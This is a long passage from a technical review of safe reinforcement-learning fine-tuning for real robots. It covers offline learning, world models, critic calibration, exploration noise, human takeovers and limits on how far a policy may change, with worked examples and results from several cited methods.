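A company that has run the arm for months may have recorded thousands of attempts, good and bad. Offline reinforcement learning uses a reward to learn from these recordings, so it can favour the better attempts, whereas plain imitation would copy all of them. The danger is that it may also favour actions nobody has tried.

Suppose the recordings show that gripping the part from above works 70% of the time, and they contain no sideways grips. The critic estimates the value of ten different sideways grips, all of which would actually work 50% of the time. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of the ten will average about 0.81. The policy will then usually replace the grip from above with a sideways grip that works less often. During online learning, the arm would try the sideways grip and fail half the time,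 which would lower the estimate. Offline training has no such correction, so the error remains until the policy runs on hardware.

A safe method therefore has to stay close to actions that the data support. The Stanford lecture describes how Physical Intelligence does this for its π*0.6 model. Robots first collect a large batch of attempts, including some in which people intervened. A value function then learns to predict how much time the task still needs. The system labels each recorded action good or bad according to whether it did better than predicted, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions with the label as an extra input. The policy imitates only actions that a robot or person took, so an untried action can't enter the training set because its value was overestimated. This also limits the policy to variations on the recorded actions.

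Offline training is also easier to repeat. If someone chooses the wrong learning rate, they can rerun training on the same data, whereas online learning would need more time on the robot. The lecture reports that this recipe doubled throughput compared with further imitation training, but argues that online learning should reach higher performance because it searches for the policy's failures more quickly.

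### Training inside a learned world model

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action, often as a video of the next few seconds. The policy can train on these predictions while the real robot stands still. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) tested this approach in a simulated racing task. A standard algorithm that learned by driving directly spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe. The methods that learned inside a world model had no unsafe steps during training.

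That zero covers only the training of the policy. A robot also has to collect data for the world model. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained world models for two real arms on 930 recorded attempts by imitation-trained policies. The best of those policies succeeded in 51.1% of test attempts on the Franka arm and 15.5% on the cheaper AgileX Piper. If the recorded attempts failed at the same rates, about 650 of the 930 were failures. Many of those would have been harmless, such as a badly folded towel, but Jiang and colleagues didn't count safety violations.

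The main weakness of a world model is that it can predict success when the real robot would fail. In one example from the paper, the model shows a successful grasp where the real gripper fails. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for an action that doesn't work. Errors also build up because the model predicts each stretch of video from its own earlier predictions. On a standard measure of visual difference, the error rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512.

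WoVR shortens the predictions by starting some of the imagined attempts near critical moments, especially ones where the policy has failed. It also updates the world model as the policy changes. In simulated tests, the average success rate was 77.5% when the world model was trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy, and 82.5% when 1,000 of those recordings came from the improved policy instead. The tests on real arms omitted this update, but practice inside the world model still raised success to 80.0% on the Franka and 28.9% on the Piper.

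For safety, the recordings must also include harmful events. If none of them shows a crushed part, the model will probably not learn to predict one, and a policy trained in the model can squeeze too hard without causing any simulated damage.

### SLAC: learning safe movements first

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) use a simulator that is too crude to teach the task but lets the robot learn a set of smooth movements that mostly avoid harm. The real robot then learns the task by choosing among these movements. They tested this on a Tiago, a two-armed mobile robot. Each command sets 17 numbers that control its base, head camera and arms.

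The work starts with a rough simulated scene, such as a whiteboard the robot can touch. Each scene took less than 20 minutes to build and contained no task reward or marks to wipe.

In this scene, the robot learns a decoder, a network that turns one high-level choice into 50 consecutive low-level commands, or five seconds of motion. The high-level choice is called a latent action. It consists of several settings, and each setting should control one feature of the scene, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera. Training maximises

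$$\sum_i \left[ I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i) \right],$$

where Zⁱ is setting i, Sⁱ is its feature, S^{¬i} stands for all the other features, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term encourages each setting to have a visible effect on its own feature, and the second discourages side effects. Hu and colleagues recommend a small λ, such as 0.1, because some features can't change without affecting others.

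This objective would reward the robot for swinging its arms into the wall if that had a distinctive effect. Hu and colleagues therefore add a safety reward with four parts:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = -0.01\lVert a\rVert^2 - 0.1\lVert a - a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2 - 0.2\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{collision}} - 0.05\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{force}}.$$

The safety reward penalises large commands, sudden changes between commands, collisions and excessive force on the robot. Its weights strongly emphasise smoothness. For a command of length 1, the size penalty is 0.01, while the penalty for reversing the command from one step to the next is 0.4, twice that for a step in collision. This should suppress shaking like that which damaged the tendons in Raffin's robot. The safety reward is a fixed penalty and not a hard limit, so a distinctive enough movement can outweigh it.

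On the real robot, the decoder stays frozen. A new task policy starts from random weights and uses the camera image and the robot's position sensors to pick a latent action every five seconds. Its early choices are random, but the decoder turns them into movements it learned under the safety reward. The reward has separate terms for looking at the target, approaching it and completing the task, and one that penalises collisions and large contact forces. The algorithm learns which settings affect which term. This helps because the policy makes only 600 choices in 50 minutes of robot time, while the robot receives 30,000 low-level commands.

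Hu and colleagues gave each method that trained in the real world 50 minutes of training per task and counted safety violations during it. SERL, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, learned from scratch with low-level commands. RLPD also used low-level commands but added data from simulated training on the task. The last method transferred a policy trained in simulation, without any real-world training.

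| Task | SLAC | SERL, from scratch | RLPD, with simulated data | Simulation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9/10, 1 violation | 0/10, 8 violations | 4/10, 34 violations | 2/10 |
| Wipe it across an obstacle | 8/10, 4 violations | 0/10, 22 violations | 2/10, 37 violations | 2/10 |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9/10, 0 violations | 0/10, 6 violations | 3/10, 26 violations | 4/10 |
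| Sweep rubbish into a held bag | 7/10, 0 violations | 0/10, 9 violations | 0/10, 33 violations | 0/10 |

Across the four tasks, SLAC had 5 violations in 200 minutes, compared with 45 for learning from scratch and 130 for RLPD. Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with an obstacle, which the decoder could not have learned to avoid because the simulated scene left it out.

Surprisingly, adding simulated experience nearly tripled the violations compared with starting from nothing. Hu and colleagues don't explain this, but the reason is probably the same as for Peng and colleagues' figures. A robot that has learned to approach the whiteboard touches it more often, and nothing in RLPD restrained the low-level commands once the robot got there. If this is right, starting with a partly competent policy can be more dangerous than starting with an incompetent one over the same amount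 of robot time.

The comparison has some limits. The table gives totals, so a light bump may count the same as a hard one. SLAC also makes decisions less often than the other methods and uses a different learning algorithm. In further tests, Hu and colleagues removed several of SLAC's components but never the safety reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed to the low count.

### Starting from a single demonstration

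*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, a method that relies more on geometric rules around the policy than on the policy's initial skill. It builds on SERL and replaces the human supervisor who, in an earlier extension called HIL-SERL, took over whenever the robot got stuck or moved into danger.

A person demonstrates the task once, for example inserting a plug into a socket, while keeping clear of obstacles. The engineer then marks a safe point to retreat to on the recorded path, and a later point where the plug is in stable contact with the socket.

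During training, a window slides forward along the recorded path, and the system finds the point in the window nearest to the gripper. It intervenes only if that point is more than 2 cm away and lies ahead of the gripper, which it judges from the angle between the direction of the path and the line from the gripper to the point. At 80 degrees, the point is ahead, so a motion planner moves the gripper towards it until it is within 5 mm. At 110 degrees, the point is behind, and the system does nothing because pulling the arm back would undo progress.

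Another rule detects when the robot is stuck. If the point on the path nearest the robot moves less than 5 mm in 20 steps while between the two marked points, the arm retreats to the safe point and replays the recorded motion up to stable contact. Once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off the rules for the rest of training. A tight workspace adds protection throughout training. In the plug task, the gripper can move only 3 cm to either side of its starting position.

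AutoSERL learned six tasks on two real arms, including inserting a USB plug, hanging a spoon and opening a drawer. Training took 8 to 45 minutes per task, and each final policy succeeded in all 50 test attempts without the rules. SERL with 20 demonstrations and the same training time succeeded in 26 of 300 attempts. AutoSERL needed no more time than HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks.

None of these results measures safety directly. Liu and colleagues don't report collisions or excessive forces during training, so the evidence for the "safety recovery mechanism" is about getting the arm unstuck. The rules also let the gripper stray 2 cm from the recorded path, so it could hit an obstacle 1 cm from that path. When the researchers removed the replay but kept the sliding window, training went worse than with plain SERL, because the window could guide the arm into positions near failure with no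 way out.

### What a competent start costs

A good starting policy narrows what the robot tries. Suppose every demonstrator approached the part from the left, although an approach 10 cm further right would be faster and clear of the wall. If the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 5 mm, the better approach is 20 standard deviations away, so the arm will practically never find it by chance. SLAC has a similar restriction, since its task policy can only combine movements that the frozen decoder can produce. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that more precise tasks might require fine-tuning the decoder, which would change the component that was trained for safety.

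Guidance that lasts too long can also hinder learning. In AutoSERL's drawer task, performance without the switch-off rule peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined as the policy came to rely on corrections.

The policy also inherits the demonstrator's speed and bad habits. If the demonstrator often brushed the rim of the bin, the policy will learn to brush it too. Reinforcement learning can remove some of this. AutoSERL turned a deliberately imperfect demonstration of 99 steps into a policy that inserted the plug in 54. But speeding up removes the safety benefit of a slow demonstration. If the arm followed the same path in 54 steps, it would have about 3.4 times as much kinetic energy, although a shorter path probably accounts for some of the saving.

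The most serious drawback is probably that the demonstrations lack recoveries. People who record demonstrations usually discard the bad ones, and a filter like Peng and colleagues' also removes any attempt in which the person broke a rule and then corrected the mistake. The training data may then contain no examples of a part slipping or a gripper jamming. Engineers can partly fix this by recording demonstrations that begin in a bad position, such as with the gripper already against the wall, so that the correct first action is to back off. This takes extra labour, and the person has to guess which mistakes the policy will make. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstration can't cover tasks that fail in many different ways. Wendl and colleagues keep their cautious starting policy as a backup after training has moved past it, which helps only if that policy can handle the situation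 it takes over.

### Choosing a start for a particular robot

For a fixed arm, demonstrations are usually the best starting point. A person can steer an arm without much training, the base can't fall over, and simulators are weakest at modelling contact, which most arm tasks depend on. If demonstrations are scarce, the chess results suggest pre-training in simulation before training on them. For moving one held object to one fixed target, AutoSERL needs the least human labour, but the engineer has to add the force limits it lacks. Offline learning makes sense for an arm that already has many recorded attempts. A world model may be worth the extra work when robot time is limited, but somebody has to check how well it predicts hard contacts before trusting a policy trained inside it.

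A legged robot should normally start in simulation. Nobody can control a four-legged robot's joints by hand quickly enough to demonstrate balance, and learning to walk takes thousands of falls, which a real robot would not survive. Simulators also model walking better than most object handling. The engineer's main job is to vary the simulated physics enough to cover the real floor, payload and motor delays, since a robot that has never slipped in simulation will not have learned how to respond when it slips on a wet floor.

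A humanoid needs simulation for balance and demonstrations for its hands, and a reach that would be harmless for a fixed arm can tip it over. The evidence is also most limited for humanoids. Mestres and colleagues ran only finished policies on their real humanoid. The closest hardware comparison that counts violations is SLAC's, on a Tiago, a wheeled robot that doesn't have to balance. The cautious choice is to keep the balance controller unchanged, support the robot from a frame and let only the arms learn at first, so that the early updates carry roughly the same risks as they would on a fixed arm.

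## Early phase: the first updates on the real robot

A good starting policy can get worse as soon as it begins to learn online. Suppose the arm at the bin starts with a policy that lifts the part in half its attempts. After a few hundred updates it may lift almost nothing, and in the meantime it tries movements that nobody demonstrated. The critic is usually the cause, because each update moves the policy towards actions with a high estimated value, even when the estimate is wrong.

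### How a bad critic spoils a good policy

A policy that learned only by imitation has no critic, so the engineer has to add one with random weights. The critic's first estimates are noise. For example, it might assign a value of 0.02 to the policy's careful grip and 0.07 to a shove towards the wall, and the update would then make the shove more likely.

In *ConRFT*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran the same online training on a real arm from two starting policies with similar success rates. One had learned purely by imitation, and the other had trained together with a critic on the same kind of data. On both tasks they compared, the imitation-only policy needed more human takeovers, which they attributed to severe forgetting early in training.

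A critic trained on recorded data can also underrate actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions outside the recordings to avoid overrating untried actions, but this often leaves all the values too low. Suppose the grip from above works 70% of the time, so its true value is 0.7 if we ignore discounting, but CQL has pushed the estimate down to 0.1. Exploration noise makes the arm grab the part by a corner, which works 30% of the time, and the critic learns a value near 0.3 for that grip. Until the critic also corrects its estimate for the grip from above, it rates the worse grip about three times as high, and the policy switches to it.

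Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced the drop to this mechanism. In a simulated pick-and-place task, CQL's performance recovered while its values climbed to their true range. In another simulated task, in which a five-fingered hand turns a pen, fine-tuning with CQL lowered the score from 55 to 13 out of 100. The problem was worst with narrow data, which makes it a concern for anyone who starts from a few similar demonstrations. When all the recordings followed one scripted route through a maze, CQL lost its initial skill and never regained it, but with varied recordings there was no such drop.

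Discarding the recorded data when online learning begins makes things even worse. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that CQL and another common method fell to almost 0% success on a simulated kitchen task and stayed there. They describe a downward spiral in the critic's value estimates. Each of the critic's targets depends on the critic's own estimate for the next step. If the robot reaches an unfamiliar state where that estimate is 0.05, the step before it gets a target of about 0.049, even if the robot was about to succeed. That low value then lowers the target for the step before that, and so on.

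### Correcting the critic first

The simplest precaution is to freeze the policy for a while and train only the critic. The robot keeps working with the starting policy, and the critic learns what that policy's actions lead to. An engineer can check the critic's estimates before letting the policy change. If the arm succeeds in half its attempts, at around step 50, the average discounted return is about 0.18 (0.5 × 0.98⁵⁰), so a critic that still estimates 0.6 at the start of an attempt isn't ready. Because the frozen policy tries few alternatives, the critic's values for other actions are still mostly guesses when the policy starts to change.

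Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a softer version in HABC, the method from *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*. For the first 500 training steps, the policy keeps imitating good data with equal weights, and the critic learns without influencing the policy.

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), acts earlier, during offline training. CQL adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises those of recorded actions. Cal-QL changes this term to

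$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right],$$

where D is the recorded data and V^μ(s) is the average return that the recorded behaviour earned from state s. Once Q falls below V^μ, the maximum no longer depends on Q, so the downward push stops. If half the recorded attempts succeeded from this state, V^μ is 0.5. The estimate for the grip from above then stays at around 0.5 or higher, and a corner grip worth 0.3 can't displace it.

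On the pen task, Cal-QL's score rose from 79 to 99. Its average regret over eleven simulated tasks was 0.22, compared with 0.41 for CQL. Regret measures how far the policy fell short throughout fine-tuning, with 1 the worst possible. For a real robot, this is more useful than the final score because it includes the bad attempts along the way. But calibration still needs enough data. When Chen and colleagues trained policies with Cal-QL alone on 20 to 30 real demonstrations per task, the policies failed every time.

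Zhou and colleagues' method, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), first collects 5,000 steps of online data with the frozen starting policy. It then starts updating the policy and critic, using an ordinary online algorithm without CQL's pessimism. The new data let the critic train on states the robot actually visits, which interrupts the downward spiral. In three simulated environments, removing the initial data collection made learning clearly worse or much more erratic.

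They also tried WSRL on a real Franka arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The starting policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes online, including 11 spent collecting the warm-up data, it succeeded in all 20. SERL, the software package that also served as a baseline for SLAC, had the same recorded data but no pre-trained policy, and still failed all 20 trials after 50 minutes. With SERL, the arm often drifted into unfamiliar positions and stopped there.

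The 18 minutes don't include the exploration that produced the recordings. Zhou and colleagues reused about 17,000 steps from an earlier online training run, roughly half an hour of motion at ten commands a second. In simulation, WSRL's performance still dipped at the start of fine-tuning but recovered quickly. The researchers didn't report collisions or contact forces for the real arm, so nobody can tell from the success rates how rough those seven minutes of learning were.

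### Keeping the demonstrations in every batch

Another way to stop the policy from drifting is to keep training it on the demonstrations. Suppose there are 20 demonstrations of 50 steps each, and the robot has since recorded 9,000 steps of its own. If batches were sampled at random from all 10,000 steps, only a tenth of the examples would come from the demonstrations. Many systems, including ConRFT, instead take half of every batch from each source, so they use each demonstrated step nine times as often as one the robot recorded itself.

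ConRFT also keeps an imitation loss alongside the critic. The policy minimises

$$\beta L_{\text{BC}} + \eta L_Q,$$

where L_BC measures the distance from the recorded actions and L_Q is the negative of the critic's estimate. Chen and colleagues usually lower β and raise η when online learning starts, but never drop the imitation term, because a sudden change of policy during contact could be unsafe.

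Zhou and colleagues found in simulation that continuing to train on offline data slowed learning and lowered final performance, but their objection applies mainly to large, mixed datasets and pessimistic algorithms. Training on a few dozen good demonstrations takes little computation, and in the first hour the engineer often wants the policy to depart from them slowly.

### What exploration noise does to the arm

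Even with a perfect critic, the robot has to try something new. How far exploration noise carries the arm depends on what a command means. In the earlier example, each command was a target position, so a 5 mm error at one step was gone at the next. Many arms instead receive a change in position. Independent increments with a standard deviation of 5 mm then add up like a random walk. After 10 seconds at ten commands a second, the gripper's drift along each axis has a standard deviation of

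$$5\ \text{mm} \times \sqrt{100} = 50\ \text{mm}$$

if nothing corrects it. In about a third of such runs the gripper would end up more than 5 cm off along a given axis, and in about one in twenty more than 10 cm.

The policy normally corrects some of this drift, since it observes the gripper's movement and steers back. It does so less reliably once the gripper has drifted away from the demonstrated positions.

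The same noise makes the arm shake. An increment of 5 mm in a tenth of a second is a velocity of 5 cm/s, and the random part of the velocity typically changes by about 7 cm/s from one command to the next. Raffin put wear from exploration first in his 2025 list of challenges in training on real robots. Much of the shaking doesn't help the robot learn. His thesis explains that a physical robot smooths out rapid commands, so successive pushes can cancel each other, especially at high control rates.

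After independent noise had damaged the tendons of the elastic neck, Raffin used generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE). It computes the noise from the policy's internal features z(s), which summarise the current state:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \theta_\epsilon\, z(s_t).$$

Here μ is the action without noise and θ_ε is a random matrix that the algorithm redraws only every n steps. Between draws, the same state gets the same offset from μ, and the offset usually changes smoothly when the robot moves smoothly. With n = 8 and ten commands a second, the algorithm keeps each matrix for 0.8 seconds.

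On four simulated walking tasks, redrawing the noise every 8 steps reduced a measure of jerky commands by 15–33% compared with independent noise. The final score rose slightly on three tasks and fell by 5% on the fourth. On the real neck, Raffin compared gSDE with ordinary training with a hand-tuned filter that removed fast changes from the commands. After two hours of training each, the two policies were about equally accurate, but the gSDE policy had roughly half the jitter. He used the same settings to train a four-legged robot to walk from scratch. It reached a basic gait in about four hours, with safety bars to keep it from tipping over.

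Smooth noise makes the arm shake less, but engineers still have to calculate how far the arm can drift and limit the size of the noise. If each random increment repeats exactly for 8 steps, the increments add up over those steps instead of cancelling, and the drift after 10 seconds grows from 50 mm to about 141 mm. Keeping the drift at 50 mm would require cutting the standard deviation from 5 mm to about 1.8 mm.

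The noise can also vary by location. Padalkar's thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), scales it to the spread of the demonstrations, so the robot explores less where people's paths nearly coincide, as in a narrow passage. In simulation, this avoided collisions with the walls. Another method, which learns a correction to a demonstrated path, hit the walls when it explored with uniform noise. Safety filters prevented those collisions, but the robot then often got stuck at the passage. On a real arm, Padalkar's method learned to join a plug-like connector in 45 attempts on average. A smoother version lowered the arm's accelerations, but in simulation it took longer to learn to avoid an obstacle.

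This approach treats agreement between demonstrators as a sign of danger, even where they merely shared a habit.

### When a person takes over

The critic and the noise determine how often the robot is about to do something unsafe, and most projects put a person next to it to intervene when that happens. In ConRFT, the operator watches every attempt with a hand-held 3D controller ready, and steers the arm when it is about to hit something, press too hard or damage its surroundings. The operator also steps in when the arm is stuck or can't recover from its position. The corrections go into the same store as the demonstrations, which supplies half of every training batch.

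HIL-SERL (2024), the supervised extension of SERL, combined such takeovers with learning from scratch. Chen and colleagues compared it with ConRFT, which starts from a pre-trained VLA, on eight tasks with a Franka arm, including opening a drawer, putting bread in a toaster and fitting a wheel to a chair. HABC used π0.5 on a two-armed robot that handled harder objects: a soft pencil pouch to fill and zip, a paper bag to open and fill, and a snack bag with a drawstring.

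| Method | Tasks | Online training per task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Eight, one arm | 15–90 minutes | 0% | 31.9% on average |
| ConRFT | The same eight | 15–90 minutes | 39.4% on average | 96.3% on average |
| HABC | Pencil pouch | More than 300 attempts | 36% | 92% |
| HABC | Paper bag | More than 300 attempts | 44% | 88% |
| HABC | Snack bag | More than 300 attempts | 12% | 38% |

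The HIL-SERL figures come from tests by Chen and colleagues, who developed a competing method. They say HIL-SERL can reach optimal policies with more time, usually over two hours per task. They also report that it needed more takeovers and collided with its surroundings more often than their method, especially early in training. This fits the argument for starting with a competent policy, but they don't give collision counts for either method.

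The results after training deserve some caution too. Six of ConRFT's eight final policies succeeded in all 20 test trials, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. For HABC, Fang and colleagues ran 50 trials per policy but report the best policy from continued training, which tends to overstate performance. On the snack bag task, the robot still failed in most attempts after the same kind of training, which shows how far a weak start can hold a robot back.

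Training a policy only to imitate human corrections works less well than one might expect. In ConRFT's comparison, a method that did this reached an average success rate of 65%, and its success rate at hanging a decorative knot fell from 55% to 50%. Fang and colleagues found that a similar method did worse than its starting policy on two of their three tasks. People correct the same mistake in different ways, and a policy trained on too many corrections gets too little training on the normal task.

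Corrections include examples of recovering from mistakes, which tidy demonstrations lack. In the recovery cases that Fang and colleagues show, the starting policy repeated a failed grasp or got stuck, while the HABC policy corrected itself and finished the task.

### Who earned the reward?

Takeovers make it harder to label the training data correctly. Suppose the policy jams the part against the wall of the bin during the first 30 steps. The operator frees it over the next 15 steps and hands back control, and the policy then lifts the part and receives a reward of 1. If the training code labels every step as part of a success, the critic learns to assign a high value to states where the part is jammed, and the policy learns to jam it again.

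It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and penalize a good action. If the operator frees the part and the policy then drops it, labeling the whole attempt a "failure" counts against the operator's correction, even though that was the best action in the attempt.

Fang and colleagues therefore split each attempt wherever control changes hands. If the policy worked alone throughout, the outcome applies to every step. If a person intervened, the outcome applies only to the policy's steps after the last takeover, and the earlier stretches get no outcome label. The policy still learns to imitate the person's actions, and those from successful attempts also help the critic learn how many steps remain.

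The labels feed a critic with two outputs, which HABC turns into a weight for each step of the policy's successful attempts. One is the probability p that the attempt will succeed from the current state. The other is the expected number of steps until success. The weight is

$$g = 1 + \tanh\left((1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\right).$$

A_v is the change in the log-odds of success over one step, and A_e is positive when one step brings the robot more than one step closer to finishing. For example, p might be 0.5 and progress as expected, so that A_e is 0. A slip that lowers p to 0.2 then gives A_v = −1.39 and a weight of 0.4, while a good regrasp that raises p to 0.8 gets a weight of 1.6. The policy therefore imitates the regrasp four times as strongly as the slip, although both belong to a successful attempt. Wrong labels on p would make these weights wrong.

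A critic that learns from one step to the next, like the one at the bin, is less likely to assign false credit, because its target uses the action the policy would take next, not the person's. It can probably still make this mistake, since a network trained on examples of a person succeeding from a jammed position may also raise its estimates for similar actions.

Fang and colleagues' closest comparison changes both the splitting and the weighting of the data, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the splitting alone. The rule also depends on an accurate record of who was in control.

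When an operator takes over just before a collision, they have identified a dangerous action, but the steps leading up to the takeover get no bad label and the force sensor records no violation. As a result, the better operators are at preventing collisions, the safer the robot looks in the data. An engineer could instead log a reason for each takeover and add a safety cost when the reason was danger, but not when it was an ordinary jam.

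### What a supervisor can't catch

A robot arm can move a long way before a person can stop it. If the person takes half a second to react, a tool moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm in that time, then another 2.5 cm while braking at 5 m/s². The total is more than the width of many bins. The policy also sends five more commands during that half-second. To keep the total distance near 5 cm, the arm would have to move at about 0.1 m/s, and a 50 cm reach would then take five seconds instead of one.

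Human supervision therefore works for problems that develop slowly, such as a part starting to jam or a gripper drifting towards the rim. It can't be the main protection against fast collisions, which is one reason to let a controller take over automatically. The operator also has less time to react as the policy learns to finish faster. ConRFT's policies went from about 58 steps per attempt to 31, which at ten commands a second shortened an attempt from almost 6 seconds to roughly 3.

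These methods also take a lot of human work. ConRFT's eight tasks took 6.5 hours of supervised online training, plus the time to collect demonstrations and train a classifier to recognise success. HABC needed 200 demonstrations per task and then rounds of 100 attempts, with operators taking over in about half of the attempts that were failing. At the snack bag task's starting success rate of 12%, the first round would have needed about 44 takeovers. Letting the other half fail saves labour and gives the critic examples of failure, but is acceptable only when a failure does no damage. One person can watch a whole fleet only once takeovers have become rare.

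Frequent rescue can also hide a weak policy. If the arm succeeds 8 times alone and 8 times after a takeover in 20 attempts, the training curve shows 80% success, although the arm succeeded unaided in only 40% of attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their own curves may overstate success for this reason, though they report their final results separately.

A policy can also come to depend on human help. If jams during training usually end in a rescue and a reward, training gives the policy little incentive to avoid them, and it may never learn what happens when nobody steps in. Splitting the credit removes part of the incentive to rely on rescues. To check for any remaining dependence, the engineer has to test the policy regularly without corrections, at low speed and with the emergency stop still active, and count every stop as a failure.

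## Late phase: limiting how far fine-tuning can change the policy

Once the arm lifts the part in most tests without human help, the goal of training becomes removing the remaining failures without breaking what already works. Engineers therefore limit how much the policy can change, for example by capping how far each action can depart from the old policy's action, or by training only a small part of the network.

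A working policy is easy to damage because a task usually has several stages and all of them have to succeed. Suppose the job at the bin has six stages, and the policy succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first five and 70% of the time at the sixth, gripping the part. It then finishes 67% of attempts. Further training raises the grip to 90%, but because all six stages share one network, the other five slip to 93% each, and the arm now finishes only 63% of attempts.

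*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of damage on a real Franka arm that had to unplug a cable from one router and plug it into another. The starting policy, π0.5 fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations, completed 10 of 20 trials. After training with EXPO-FT, which keeps updating the VLA's main network, the policy completed only 4 of 20. It sometimes failed even at unplugging, which the starting policy did reliably. Twenty trials are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison left out the human corrections that EXPO-FT normally includes.

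Limiting how far fine-tuning can change the policy also helps with safety. By this point people have watched the starting policy for many hours and know roughly how it fails. That knowledge applies to the fine-tuned policy only to the extent that the two behave alike.

### A bounded correction to a frozen policy

The most direct restriction is to freeze the working policy and train a second, smaller network to correct its actions. This second network is a residual policy. Su, Yang and colleagues use several of them in their method, PARTS. When one is active, the robot executes

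$$a_t = \mathcal{C}\left(\bar{a}_t + B \odot M \odot u_t\right), \qquad u_t \in [-1, 1]^d,$$

where ā_t is the frozen policy's action, u_t is the learned correction and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The mask M has a 1 for every coordinate that training may correct and a 0 for the others. B sets the largest correction in physical units, and 𝒞 keeps the final command within the robot's permitted range. An untrained residual policy outputs zero, so without exploration noise the robot starts by doing exactly what the frozen policy would do. The noise enters before the clipping to [−1, 1], so random corrections obey the same bound as learned ones.

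In one PARTS task, sorting LEGO bricks, the bricks were smaller than those in the demonstrations, and the gripper often didn't close far enough to hold them. For the grasp, the mask therefore let fine-tuning change only the gripper opening, one of seven coordinates for each arm, while the frozen policy still controlled the arm's path. The bound on this change was ±0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to fully close a half-open gripper, so a policy with this bound could still crush a fragile part.

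A bound on each action also doesn't limit where the arm can end up. Suppose the gripper at the bin is 30 mm from the wall, each command is a change in position, and the residual policy can add at most 5 mm per step. At ten steps a second, a correction that keeps pushing towards the wall crosses the gap in 6 steps, or 0.6 seconds, barely longer than the half-second a supervisor needs to react. The bound limits the correction's speed, here to 5 cm/s, and that limit depends on the command rate. At 50 steps a second, the same 5 mm bound allows 25 cm/s, and the gripper reaches the wall in 0.12 seconds.

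The frozen policy may partly correct the offset, since it observes the gripper's position and steers towards its usual path. If it removes 20% of the offset at every step, the gripper settles 25 mm off the path and never reaches the wall. If it removes only 10%, the offset approaches 50 mm and passes 30 mm on the ninth step. The stronger correction is not guaranteed, because the frozen policy has rarely operated with the gripper so far off its path.

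The engineer therefore needs a workspace limit as well. A simple version clips each target position to a box,

$$p_{\text{target}} = \text{clip}(p_t + a_t,\; p_{\min},\; p_{\max}),$$

where p_t is the current position and a_t is the whole command, including the frozen policy's part. The box has to end short of the wall by at least the stopping distance, such as the 2.5 cm in the earlier example of a tool moving at 0.5 m/s. It also has to allow for the width of the gripper and whatever it is holding. A box is little help when the task itself requires contact, as plugging in a cable does. The danger there is force, which needs a separate limit.

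### A penalty on leaving the starting policy

In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence also freeze the VLA during online learning, but their small network replaces the VLA's actions instead of adding to them. They first train an encoder that compresses the VLA's internal features into one short vector, the RL token. A decoder has to reconstruct the original features from this vector, which forces the encoder to keep the useful information. Then they freeze both the VLA and the encoder.

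Online learning trains only a small policy and a critic, each with two layers of 256 units on three of the four tasks. The small policy receives the RL token, the robot's own joint or gripper readings, and the next ten actions that the VLA proposes, which cover 0.2 seconds. It outputs ten actions of its own. Training minimises

$$L = -Q(x, a) + \beta \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2,$$

where x is the input without the proposal, a is the small policy's output, ã is the VLA's proposal and β sets the price of departing from it.

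This penalty sets no hard limit on how far the policy can depart, so it protects least where the critic's error is greatest. If the critic's estimate rises by g for every millimetre of departure along a single coordinate, the loss is lowest at a departure of g/(2β). With g at 0.1 and β at 0.01, that is 5 mm. If the critic is wrong and g comes out as 0.4, the policy departs by 20 mm, whereas a residual policy with a 5 mm bound would still have stopped at 5 mm per step.

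Many algorithms instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ, it equals ‖μ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ²), where μ and μ_ref are their average actions. This is the same as the squared penalty with β = 1/(2σ²).

It also matters which policy the penalty measures distance from. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from the one that collected the latest data, so the reference changes during training. If each update shifts the gripper's path by up to 1 mm, then 200 updates in the same direction could shift it by 20 cm. A penalty on distance from the frozen starting policy pulls the path back toward the original, no matter how many updates came before.

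Xu and colleagues tested versions of their method with parts removed on the task of plugging in an Ethernet cable. Removing the penalty by setting β to 0 caused the largest drop in performance. Another version kept the penalty but hid the VLA's proposal from the small policy. Early exploration then drifted, and the robot occasionally behaved in degenerate ways. The policy eventually matched the full method, but after more failed attempts, which comparing only the finished policies would not show.

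The small policy can also fail in the opposite way, by copying the VLA, because copying makes the penalty zero. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues replaced the VLA's proposal with zeros in half the training examples, so the network had to learn to produce actions by itself.

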